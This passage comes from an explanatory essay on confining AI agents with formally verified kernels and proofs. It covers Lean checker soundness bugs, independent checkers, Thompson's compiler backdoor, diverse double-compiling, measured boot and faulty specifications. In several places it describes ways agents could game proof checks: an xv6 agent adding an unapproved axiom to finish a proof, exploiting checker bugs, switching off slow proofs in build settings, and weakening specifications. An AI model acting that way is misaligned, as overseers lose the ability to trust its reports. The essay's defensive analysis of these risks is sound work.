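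Several hours per change is fast compared with human proof work but slow compared with the rate at which agents write code. In the earlier example, the organisation's agents propose 400 changes a month to its enforcing code. If each change needed three hours of proof repair and the repairs ran one at a time, they would take 1,200 hours, but a month has only about 720. The organisation could repair the proof once a day for all of that day's changes, or verify only the parts that change rarely, such as the kernel.

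An agent can fail to repair a proof because it missed a valid argument or because the new code has a bug, as happened with ialloc, and the failure alone does not show which. An agent told to get the proof working again has a reason to treat every failure as a problem with the proof. Tools that search for counterexamples, like those in He and colleagues' program, can sometimes show that a goal is false, but someone still has to decide whether to change the code or the theorem.

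A successful repair, on the other hand, can justify a change that people are unsure about. The bug behind the ialloc failure needed an unusual fix, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich worried that it might break another part of the file system. Once they had a proof of the whole patched kernel, they were confident enough to add the fix to the official version of xv6.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small kernel, and experts who had designed the proof supervised the repairs. The researchers do not report how many repairs the agents attempted or how often they needed help. The Zhejiang and He teams' tests suggest that agents could take over many routine seL4 proofs too, but those tests used finished theorems, so they did not cover changes that need a new invariant.

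An organisation also needs a plan for when a proof repair takes too long. Usually it can keep running the old kernel, which still has its proof. But the change may fix a flaw in code that the proof does not cover, as with the Arm register fault in seL4. The organisation must then either leave the flaw in place until the proof is repaired or run the new kernel without a complete proof in the meantime.

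## Can the proof checker and the compiler be trusted?

Neither the proof checker nor the compiler deserves complete trust on its own. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several bugs that let Lean's proof checker accept false statements. Compilers are much larger than proof checkers, and a compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. An organisation that accepts proofs from its agents depends on both tools, but it can greatly reduce this dependence by running several independent checkers and proving properties of the compiled program.

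### The small core of a proof assistant

People and agents write proofs as short commands, such as "simplify" or "use induction on *n*", and programs called tactics work out most of the logical steps. Tactics have bugs, but these do no harm as long as a small core checks the results.

Isabelle, the proof assistant behind the seL4 proofs, treats a theorem as a special kind of value that only a few trusted functions can create. One such function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic can compute whatever it likes, but it has to call these functions to obtain a theorem. In Lean and Rocq, tactics instead write out the whole proof in full detail, and the proof checker examines it afterwards. As *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, people can store such a proof and check it again later. They can also give it to a different checker. Neither design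 is safe if the core itself has a bug. (Developers call this core the kernel of the proof assistant, but here "kernel" always means the kernel of an operating system.)

### Valid proofs of another statement

In Lean, a layer called the elaborator translates what the author typed into the exact formal statement that the checker receives. An error in the elaborator can't make a correct checker accept an invalid proof, but the checker may receive a different statement from the one a reader sees on the screen.

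An author can also do this on purpose, because Lean files may define new notation. Suppose a theorem reads "the agent's writes ⊆ the permitted writes". If an imported file has redefined ⊆ so that it always gives a true statement, the checker will correctly accept a proof that establishes nothing about the agent's writes. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* points out that an author can even replace the code that processes the word "theorem".

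De Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that restricting these features, as some users suggested, is misguided because an attacker can skip the elaborator by writing Lean's stored files directly. The checker therefore has to reject every bad proof by itself, and users need a separate way to confirm the statement being proved.

Lean has a tool for this called comparator. Someone the organisation trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and the agent supplies a solution file. Comparator checks that the two files state the same theorem after translation, including every definition the theorem uses. It can't check whether the trusted person wrote the right theorem.

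Lean files can also run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, so an agent's proof could tamper with the Lean installation that will check it. Comparator therefore processes the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which the checkers read outside the sandbox. The check then depends on a sandbox, which is a problem if the proof is about the software that sandboxes agents. An organisation can reduce the risk by processing the agent's files on a separate machine and passing only the exported data to the machine that runs the checkers.

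### Finding gaps and added axioms

An author who can't finish a proof in Lean can write "sorry" in the gap, as in Isabelle. Lean then shows a warning and fills the gap with an axiom. If a later theorem relies on the unfinished result, the editor still puts its usual marks of success next to that theorem. A command that lists every axiom behind a theorem reveals the problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that are harmless. Anything else the command lists is a gap, an axiom that somebody added, or a result that Lean obtained by running compiled code.

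To save time on long calculations, Lean can compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer as an axiom, so the proof also depends on the compiler. The security company Trail of Bits showed the danger in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). While testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, its researchers found a text-handling function that behaved differently when compiled. For a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and the researchers used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

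The core checker worked correctly in this case, and the proof's list of axioms included a fourth that named the compiled calculation. An organisation that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. It would also have to do without the shortcut of compiled calculations, because independent checkers don't have Lean's compiler and can't repeat them.

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking:

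| Check | What it adds | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Success marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | The axioms and the imported files |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and added axioms in everything the theorem uses | Honest authors of the imported files |
| Checking the stored proofs again | Finds theorems that code slipped in without showing them to the checker | A build machine that nobody has compromised, and unchanged notation |
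| Comparator with several checkers | Finds altered statements, most malicious code and bugs in any single checker | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and Lean's logic |

The reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the last level for both. Many people stop at an earlier level. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code, but nobody had yet run the necessary checks on all of it.

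### The flaws that people and AI models found in 2026

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's checker had very few known soundness bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (22 July 2026) reports one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let malicious code make the checker accept a proof of any statement, but the code had to run in the same process as the checker, where cruder attacks were already possible.

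The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was false. It defined a data type with an extra argument that the rest of the definition never used. The checker rewrites such definitions into a simpler form, and the rewriting removed the unused argument before the checker had examined it. An author could put something meaningless there and derive a contradiction.

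On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could also make comparator accept a false proof.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the checker with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and the model found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the fixes up to 10 August. They cover five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false proof pass comparator if the user ran only Lean's official checker.

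These bugs cast little doubt on older proofs by honest authors. According to de Moura, the Collatz bug and those from OpenAI's search affect only code that passes definitions directly to the checker, and ordinary proofs don't do this. An agent trying to get a bad proof accepted might well do so if it knew how.

So far, agents seem not to have exploited bugs in the checker without a person asking them to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had told it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He works on Lean, so he would probably hear of such cases, but he can't see what happens inside AI companies. One of the specialists behind the wager suspects that some of OpenAI's bugs may have turned up when models cheated during training, but offers no evidence. The agent in the xv6 project that added an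 axiom to finish its proof took a shortcut that its supervisors had not approved. An agent could exploit a checker bug for the same reason, though it would need more skill.

Specialists have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The one betting against it writes and reviews Lean code for a living. He expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by models, but thinks experts would notice this kind of cheating because it needs unusual code and a malformed definition behaves oddly when people inspect it in different ways.

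Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Breitner mentions that they also had a spike of bugs in 2026. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted certain circular definitions that led to a contradiction, and Isabelle's developers later fixed this.

### Independent checkers

Because Lean writes its proofs out in full, anyone can write another checker for them. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have the Collatz bug, and it caught all the bugs from OpenAI's search. But a version of nanoda from a week earlier accepted Kumar's disproof because of a separate bug. The disproof used exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it in the spot that Lean's checker overlooked. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

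A third checker, lean4lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official one because its author, Mario Carneiro, had carried over that part of the official design. Checkers that share a design can share its mistakes, just as reviewers running the same model can. But disagreements between checkers are easier to interpret than disagreements between reviewers, because checkers follow almost exactly the same rules. If one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, that points to a bug, except in a few corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

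Lean Kernel Arena runs independent checkers, 36 of them by December 2026, on a common set of proofs. Nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's official checker now reject all 97 invalid proofs in the set. This mainly shows that they no longer make known mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that tests do little for soundness, since soundness bugs tend to be in places where the developer never thought of the possible error.

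A proof about the checker covers those places too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote in Lean and proved sound under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a matching construction in ordinary set theory in which the accepted theorems are true. A false theorem can't be true in such a construction, so con-leche can't accept one if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

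This reasoning is circular, because Lean's official checker checked the proof about con-leche. If Claude had used a bug in the official checker to pass off a bad proof, con-leche could be unsound. But the arena includes con-leche's own files among its test proofs, and nanoda and several other checkers accept them, so a bad proof would have to exploit a bug in each of those checkers as well.

A compiler bug could also make con-leche work incorrectly. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Lean now comes with con-leche, the Rust version (called con-ron), nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

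In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had helped to find. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that the checker nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the checker con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche than the one that came with Lean, which could not check the proof because it did not support one of the data types.

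Claude Code ran Sutherland's checks, so AI models from the same family helped both to write the proof and to test it. Other people didn't have to rely on those checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people built the proof themselves and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. An organisation could have a proof about its kernel checked in the same way, although few outsiders would volunteer to do it.

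Running more checkers does not help if the logic itself is inconsistent. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) showed that the two systems prove exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Statements about what a program can do fit into this class, so Lean could prove a false one only if that set theory could too. Logicians have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, and a flaw in an agent's sandbox is far more likely to come from somewhere else.

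### Unverified code beneath a verified program

*log who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, that shows where else a flaw can come from. Lean-zip has a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. After the theorems and documentation had been removed, a Claude agent searched the code for bugs over a weekend, using standard bug-hunting tools that ran the program more than 105 million times.

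The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the support library that comes with every compiled Lean program. After requesting memory, a program could write past the end of the space it received. This bug affected every version of Lean released up to then. The agent also found a way to make lean-zip stop working by giving a malformed file to its archive reader, which nobody had verified.

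The theorem about lean-zip remained true. It describes a mathematical function, but the machine runs compiled code and a support library that the theorem does not cover. A network proxy written and verified in Lean would have had the same weakness. Checkers written in Lean also use that support library, which is another reason to run con-ron as well as con-leche.

### Thompson's compiler

The support library's bug was in source code that anyone could read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can add a backdoor that no source code contains. The attack works because compilers usually compile themselves. For example, programmers write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to build the next version. The attacker takes these steps:

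1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it. The login program's own source still looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the trick.
2. Add another rule so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both rules into the new compiler. This requires the rules to reproduce themselves, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.
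3. Compile this source code once, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original, clean source code.

Whenever someone builds the compiler from its clean source, the installed compiler inserts both rules into the new one. Reading the source of the compiler and the login program doesn't reveal the backdoor, and rebuilding them doesn't remove it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects you from this.

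In a system that confines agents, a malicious compiler could target the function that looks up capabilities. The proof that seL4's C code meets its specification would still be valid, but the compiled kernel would give an agent access that the specification forbids.

Agents can write compilers too. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. An agent that writes only source code can't carry out Thompson's attack, because the attack requires someone to install a compiler that doesn't match its source. An organisation can block the attack by denying agents access to the machines that build and install compilers, though this is harder if agents also maintain those machines.

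An ordinary-looking mistake in the compiler would be an easier way to compromise the kernel. Compilers use rules to identify unnecessary checks in a program, then remove them to make it faster. If an agent gets one of these rules slightly wrong, by accident or on purpose, the compiler might remove a security check from the kernel. The flaw would be visible in the compiler's source, but a reviewer would need to understand the rule very well to notice it.

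### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler published a test for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose an organisation has a compiler's source code *S* and a suspect binary *A* that is said to be compiled from *S*. To run the test, it needs a second compiler, *T*, that other people wrote. *T* may be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it can compile *S*.

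The organisation first checks that *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *S*. It then compiles *S* with *T*, which gives a binary *B₁*, and compiles *S* again with *B₁*, which gives *B₂*. Writing *C*(*S*) for the result of compiling *S* with *C*:

*B₁* = *T*(*S*),  *B₂* = *B₁*(*S*),  and the test is whether *B₂* = *A*

*B₁* usually differs from *A*, because the two compilers that built them generate machine code in different ways. But both are supposed to be versions of the compiler that *S* describes, so they should translate any program, including *S* itself, into machine code that is identical bit for bit. A hidden rule in *A* would copy itself into *A*'s output but be missing from *B₂*, so the two outputs would differ.

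If they are equal, *A* matches its source code, provided that *T* does not contain the same backdoor and that compiling the same source always gives the same result. *T* can have bugs or even a different backdoor, as long as they don't affect how it compiles *S*. Equality does not show that *S* is correct, so the test would miss the faulty rule for removing checks. A difference does not prove an attack, since a harmless detail such as a stored date can also cause a difference. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a very large C compiler, with an Intel compiler as *T*.

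The test would be less work if an organisation had an agent write *T*. But if the same model had also worked on *A*, the organisation would again be relying on a single author. A securely stored compiler binary from before language models could program is a better choice, because no model can have tampered with it. An old compiler may be unable to compile modern source code directly, so the organisation may have to compile several intermediate versions first.

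### Checking the compiled program

A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, has a proof that it translates every program correctly. The seL4 team instead used an ordinary compiler and checked its output, an approach called translation validation. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein described it in 2013 in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*.

Their tools start from the compiled kernel and a formal model of the processor's instructions. One tool turns the machine code of each function into a mathematical description of what it does, with a proof that the description is right. Another turns the function's C version into a description of the same form. The tools then match corresponding points in the two descriptions, such as the start of each loop. Automatic solvers try to show that if both versions start a stretch of code with the same values, they finish it with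 the same values and the same contents of memory.

If the compiler removes a check that mattered, the source and the compiled code behave differently on some input, and the proof fails. It would also fail if the compiler inserted a backdoor of the kind Thompson described, whoever wrote the compiler. But the proof can also fail because the compiler did something correct that the tools can't follow. The earlier proof covered about 9,500 lines of C. The method worked for all the functions in that code when GCC applied moderate optimisation, and for most of them with stronger optimisation. It did not cover the kernel's assembly code. The method was first used for 32-bit Arm, and the team later added 64-bit RISC-V.

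The compiler no longer has to be trusted for the functions that pass, but the processor model, the solvers and the matching tools must be. The work also has to be repeated for every new binary, but it is almost entirely automatic, so it takes less effort than repairing a proof by hand.

The xv6 project proved its theorem directly about the machine instructions, without comparing them with the C code, as Anthropic and Theorem did for open-source libraries. This requires trusting fewer tools than translation validation does, but changing the compiler takes more work because the new machine code can affect the whole proof. With translation validation, the proof about the C code stays the same.

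### From the checked binary to the running machine

All this work is wasted unless the machine runs the same binary that the proof covers. An organisation can check this by comparing the two binaries' hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

Reproducible builds let other people confirm which source code a binary came from. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often produce different files because they include details such as the time or a folder name, which developers have to remove first. Several parties can then build the kernel on machines they control and compare the hashes. If an agent has tampered with one of the machines, the hash from that machine will not match the others. However, if everyone uses the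 same compromised compiler, they will all get the same bad binary, so reproducible builds must be combined with one of the methods for checking the compiler or its output.

Measured boot shows which binary a machine actually started. Many computers have a security chip with registers that software can't set to a value of its choice. While the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the chip before running it. The chip combines this with the register's old value *r*:

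*r′* = H(*r* ‖ hash of the next program)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order, and a program that starts later can't undo what the chip has already recorded. To check the machine, another computer sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, which prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The other computer then compares the value with the one it expects for the kernel that has the proof.

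Measured boot only records what started, whereas secure boot blocks any program without a valid signature. Both depend on the chip and on the first program in the sequence, which nothing has measured. Neither detects later changes to the kernel in memory, which the proofs about the kernel are meant to rule out. The organisation also has to store the list of expected values and the signing keys where its agents can't reach them, because an agent that could edit the list or sign a kernel could get its own version of the kernel accepted without changing the proof.

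## Who decides what is to be proved?

Whoever writes the specification decides what a proof establishes. Even if an organisation's machines run exactly the binary that a proof covers, and several independent checkers accept the proof, the agents on those machines are confined as intended only if the theorem describes the confinement the organisation wants. No checker can confirm that it does. An agent that writes the specification as well as the code and the proof therefore sets the standard for its own work.

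### A specification for granting capabilities

An orchestrator might have a function that gives capabilities to a new agent when its parent agent requests them. The requirement in English might be: "A new agent gets the capabilities that its parent requests for it, as long as the parent holds them and the policy allows the new agent to have them. Nothing else changes."

A specification for such a function usually has a precondition *P*, which the input must meet, and a postcondition *Q*, which the output must then meet. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) gives the theorem to prove about a piece of code *C*:

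∀*x*, *y*: *P*(*x*) ∧ *y* = *C*(*x*) ⟹ *Q*(*x*, *y*)

In the example, the precondition is that the new agent *n* holds no capabilities yet. Write held(*a*) for the capabilities that agent *a* holds before the call, and held′(*a*) for those it holds afterwards. If the parent *p* requests the set *r*, the postcondition is:

held′(*n*) = *r* ∩ held(*p*) ∩ allowed(*n*), and held′(*a*) = held(*a*) for every other agent *a*

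Suppose the parent holds capabilities for the inbox and for payments, and requests both for an email agent whose policy allows only the inbox. The email agent gets only the inbox. But a small error in this specification, or in what surrounds it, can leave the organisation unprotected even though the proof is valid.

### Premises that nothing satisfies

A theorem of the form "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is impossible, and logicians then call it vacuous. Suppose an agent adds a second precondition, that *n* is a registered agent, and a definition in another file requires every registered agent to hold at least one capability. No call can meet both preconditions, because the first requires *n* to hold no capabilities. The theorem is then true of any code, including code that gives every new agent the payments capability.

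Models that translate mathematics into formal statements can turn a false claim into a provable one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from FaithformBench, a test of such models by Cornish and colleagues. One model had to translate a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version was vacuously true and could be proved. Cornish and colleagues found this kind of silent correction in all the specially trained translators they tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements.

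An organisation can catch this error by asking for a proof that at least one realistic state meets the preconditions. For the grant function, no such proof exists, and someone who tried to write one would be led to the conflicting definitions.

### What a specification leaves out

Suppose the author forgets the last part of the postcondition, which requires every other agent's capabilities to stay unchanged. The function could then give the email agent exactly what it should have and also give the payments capability to another agent that is already running. *claimcheck* (2026) uses the example of a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

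A theorem can also leave out part of what an attacker can do. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, had Claude formalise the main theorems about VEIL, a tool that lets people prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. The theorems relied on about thirty pages of arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude's definitions contained easily missed errors. Claude described attackers who, partway through the protocol, lacked information that a real attacker would already have, so a theorem about them guarantees less than its readers think.

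Claude also kept mixing up the order of "for every" and "there exists". In a theorem about confinement, "for every agent, there is a capability it cannot get" is weaker than "there is a capability that no agent can get". The first statement is almost useless to an organisation that wants to keep all its agents away from payments.

These look like honest mistakes. Even when an error in a definition had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the paper's stronger version along the way, although the weaker one would have been easier. Dalal never caught Claude adding axioms, which an agent in the xv6 project did. The work also exposed an error in the paper, which called one protocol's privacy guarantee perfect when it was only statistical, so a tiny leak was possible.

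### A model that differs from the code

The proof may also describe a simpler system than the one that runs. Suppose the model of the orchestrator treats a grant as a single step. The real orchestrator handles several requests at once, so the function can confirm that the parent holds the payments capability, and an administrator can revoke it before the function gives it to the new agent. The model doesn't include this sequence of events, so the proof succeeds.

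A debate about the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, centres on this gap. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the library's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, say the bugs are real and the result is good news. But they argue that such a run does not show the code is correct, because the Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the original code. Claude might drop an error path, or assume that one function never calls back into another, and the proofs would not reveal either mistake.

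The gap matters less for finding bugs, because developers can confirm each bug in the real code. As Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, a bug report claims that one failing case exists, whereas a proof makes a claim about every case, so a mistake anywhere in the definitions or the model can undo the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite evidence that models often describe the wrong system. The SysMoBench team asked Claude for a specification of etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A generated specification of another system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the code overwrites. Across leading models, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about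 46% on agreement with the code.

One remedy is to have an ordinary program translate the code into the proof assistant's language by fixed rules. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once for every program, whereas an AI model may make a different mistake each time. An easier check is to run the formal model and the code on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some differences but cannot rule out others. Proofs about compiled programs avoid the translation, but Keles notes that people still have to check the formal models of the processor and of Linux.

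### Unverified code around a verified core

A proof about the grant function doesn't cover the code that calls it. Suppose an unverified wrapper looks up the new agent's policy and passes it to the function as allowed(*n*). If the policy file has no entry for the agent, the wrapper passes the set of all capabilities, when it should pass the empty set. The function then correctly gives the new agent everything its parent holds and requests.

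In 2026 two companies, Symbolic Software and Cryspen, argued in public about flaws like this one. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for marketing its encryption library, libcrux, as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software had found five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In one, a message counter could silently return to zero and make the software reuse a value that must never repeat. An attacker could then read or forge messages.

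Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, arguing that verification had never meant freedom from bugs. Over a decade of projects, bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components had stayed free of them. HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, comes from 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users had found bugs in the small amount of unverified C shipped with it. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

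Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described three errors. One was in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. At one step, the standard multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, you add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 1, this turned 0 into 832.

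The library's code did this step correctly, so a proof that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, while the project's documentation listed the module as verified. Another of the three errors was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, which went undetected because the default settings skipped slow proofs. Bhargavan had written that every change must be verified again before it is merged, but Symbolic Software found no automatic build that enabled the slow proofs.

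In the June 2026 revision of *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, where Cryspen says bugs usually appear, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, so Cryspen's claim about its verified code did not hold up. The ML-KEM mistake did not make the library compute wrong answers, but users had less assurance than the documentation described. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security services and so has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

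The companies also disagree about how Cryspen treated the reports. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post hostile to Cryspen, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

An agent that can edit build settings could switch off an inconvenient proof in the same way, so an acceptance gate has to treat a skipped proof as a failed one. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gaps in Amazon's verified encryption code and argues that projects differ mainly in how clearly they document the gaps and whether they run the proofs with every change.

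### When people write the specifications

Having people write the specifications does not solve the problem by itself. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. For each problem, an agent writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. The agent then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. The best systems in the original tests completed one problem. In the audit, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed up to 59.

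Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they should have used "if … then". For the grant function, this mistake would turn "if the policy allows payments, the agent gets the capability" into "the policy allows payments and the agent gets the capability". No code can satisfy the second version when the policy forbids payments.

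Sosso and colleagues also let the agents write their own specifications and prove programs correct against them. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%), GPT-5.4 on 90.4% and Kimi K2.5 on 75.2%. A success counted only if the specification was a reasonable reading of the English description. The agents judged this themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. Each problem was also only a single function, so the scores don't show how well agents would specify a kernel or an orchestrator.

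The most worrying result for confinement is that proofs often succeeded without revealing that the specification was bad. Claude proved programs correct on 34 of the problems with faulty specifications or definitions, and the agents did this more often when the fault weakened the specification. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed far more of the faults, but it can also mislead, because CLEVER's test counts any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

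In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the agents' specifications followed a different reasonable reading of the English. Most of these disagreements concerned unusual inputs. For example, the English requirement for the grant function is ambiguous when a parent requests one capability that it holds and one that it doesn't. The function could grant the first or refuse the whole request. The formal version above grants the first, but the organisation might prefer a refusal, since an excessive request could be a sign of prompt injection. Somebody who knows what the organisation wants has to choose between such readings. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading for the problems it had not yet matched only raised its matches from 61 to 65 of the 80 sound references.

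### Checking a specification

The obvious safeguard is to have people read the theorem, which works better when the theorem and its definitions are short. But the definitions can be long, as with xv6, and Dalal reports that auditing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct's team had Claude build a page that showed each English theorem beside its formal version, and found most of the errors only once they had the page. Keles suggests that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved, along with everything the proof assumes.

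People can also prove things about the specification, as the seL4 team did with its security theorems. For the grant function, a useful property is that no agent ever holds more than the policy allows:

held(*a*) ⊆ allowed(*a*) for every agent *a*

If this property holds before a grant and the policy stays the same, it also holds afterwards, because the new agent receives a subset of allowed(*n*) and every other agent keeps what it had. By induction, it holds after any number of grants. If the specification had left out the part about other agents, this proof would fail, because those agents could then gain anything. The property is also shorter than the full specification, so a manager or an auditor can judge it more easily.

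Tests can catch some of the same errors. In the earlier example, the specification should accept the result in which the email agent gets only the inbox, and reject one in which the email agent also gets payments or another agent gets them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes automatic measures of this kind that found five faulty or wrongly labelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. In Lean, each test can become a small theorem, but proving it may be hard if the specification refers to infinitely many cases. *AuXSpec* (2026) therefore trains models to write specifications with postconditions that a computer can run on the tests. But in earlier work by Feng and colleagues, automatically generated tests flagged only 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries, while the later audit found 80 faulty references.

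Another safeguard is to have someone else write the specification, which guards against both shared misunderstandings and authors who weaken the specification to suit their code. After the VEIL experiment, Dalal recommended writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the model only for proofs. Anthropic took a related approach in its work on open-source libraries, where Claude proved statements that came from existing fuzz tests.

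The CLEVER audit suggests combining people and agents, since people wrote the faulty references and agents found the faults. A person could write the specification, and agents running different models could each write their own from the same English requirement and look for disagreements. But the person should make the final decision, because AI judges also miss faults. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges overlooked a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs.

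*Specula* (2026) is more optimistic about leaving people out. Its developers built a system whose agents write specifications of existing code and search them for bugs without supervision, and they consider the method reliable even though the agents are not. That may be enough for finding bugs, where a false alarm wastes some time. A specification at an acceptance gate needs to be more reliable, because an error in it can let a flawed change through without any alarm.

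Larger projects will face the same choice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an attempt to build software that runs language models for many customers, with machine-checked proofs of important properties. Keystone's funder, the British research agency ARIA, works from the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the proofs, but someone still has to define the properties to be proved. One of these is isolation between customers whose requests share a graphics processor. If the definition of isolation covers only what one customer can read from another's memory, the proof will not rule out leaks through timing.

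## What still has to be trusted above a verified kernel?

A verified kernel enforces the capabilities held by the programs running on it. An organisation still has to trust the software and settings that determine those capabilities, and the programs that act for the agents. The supplier-payments team that Alhindi built on seL4 is a useful example because Alhindi lists its entire trusted computing base.

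### A team of agents on seL4

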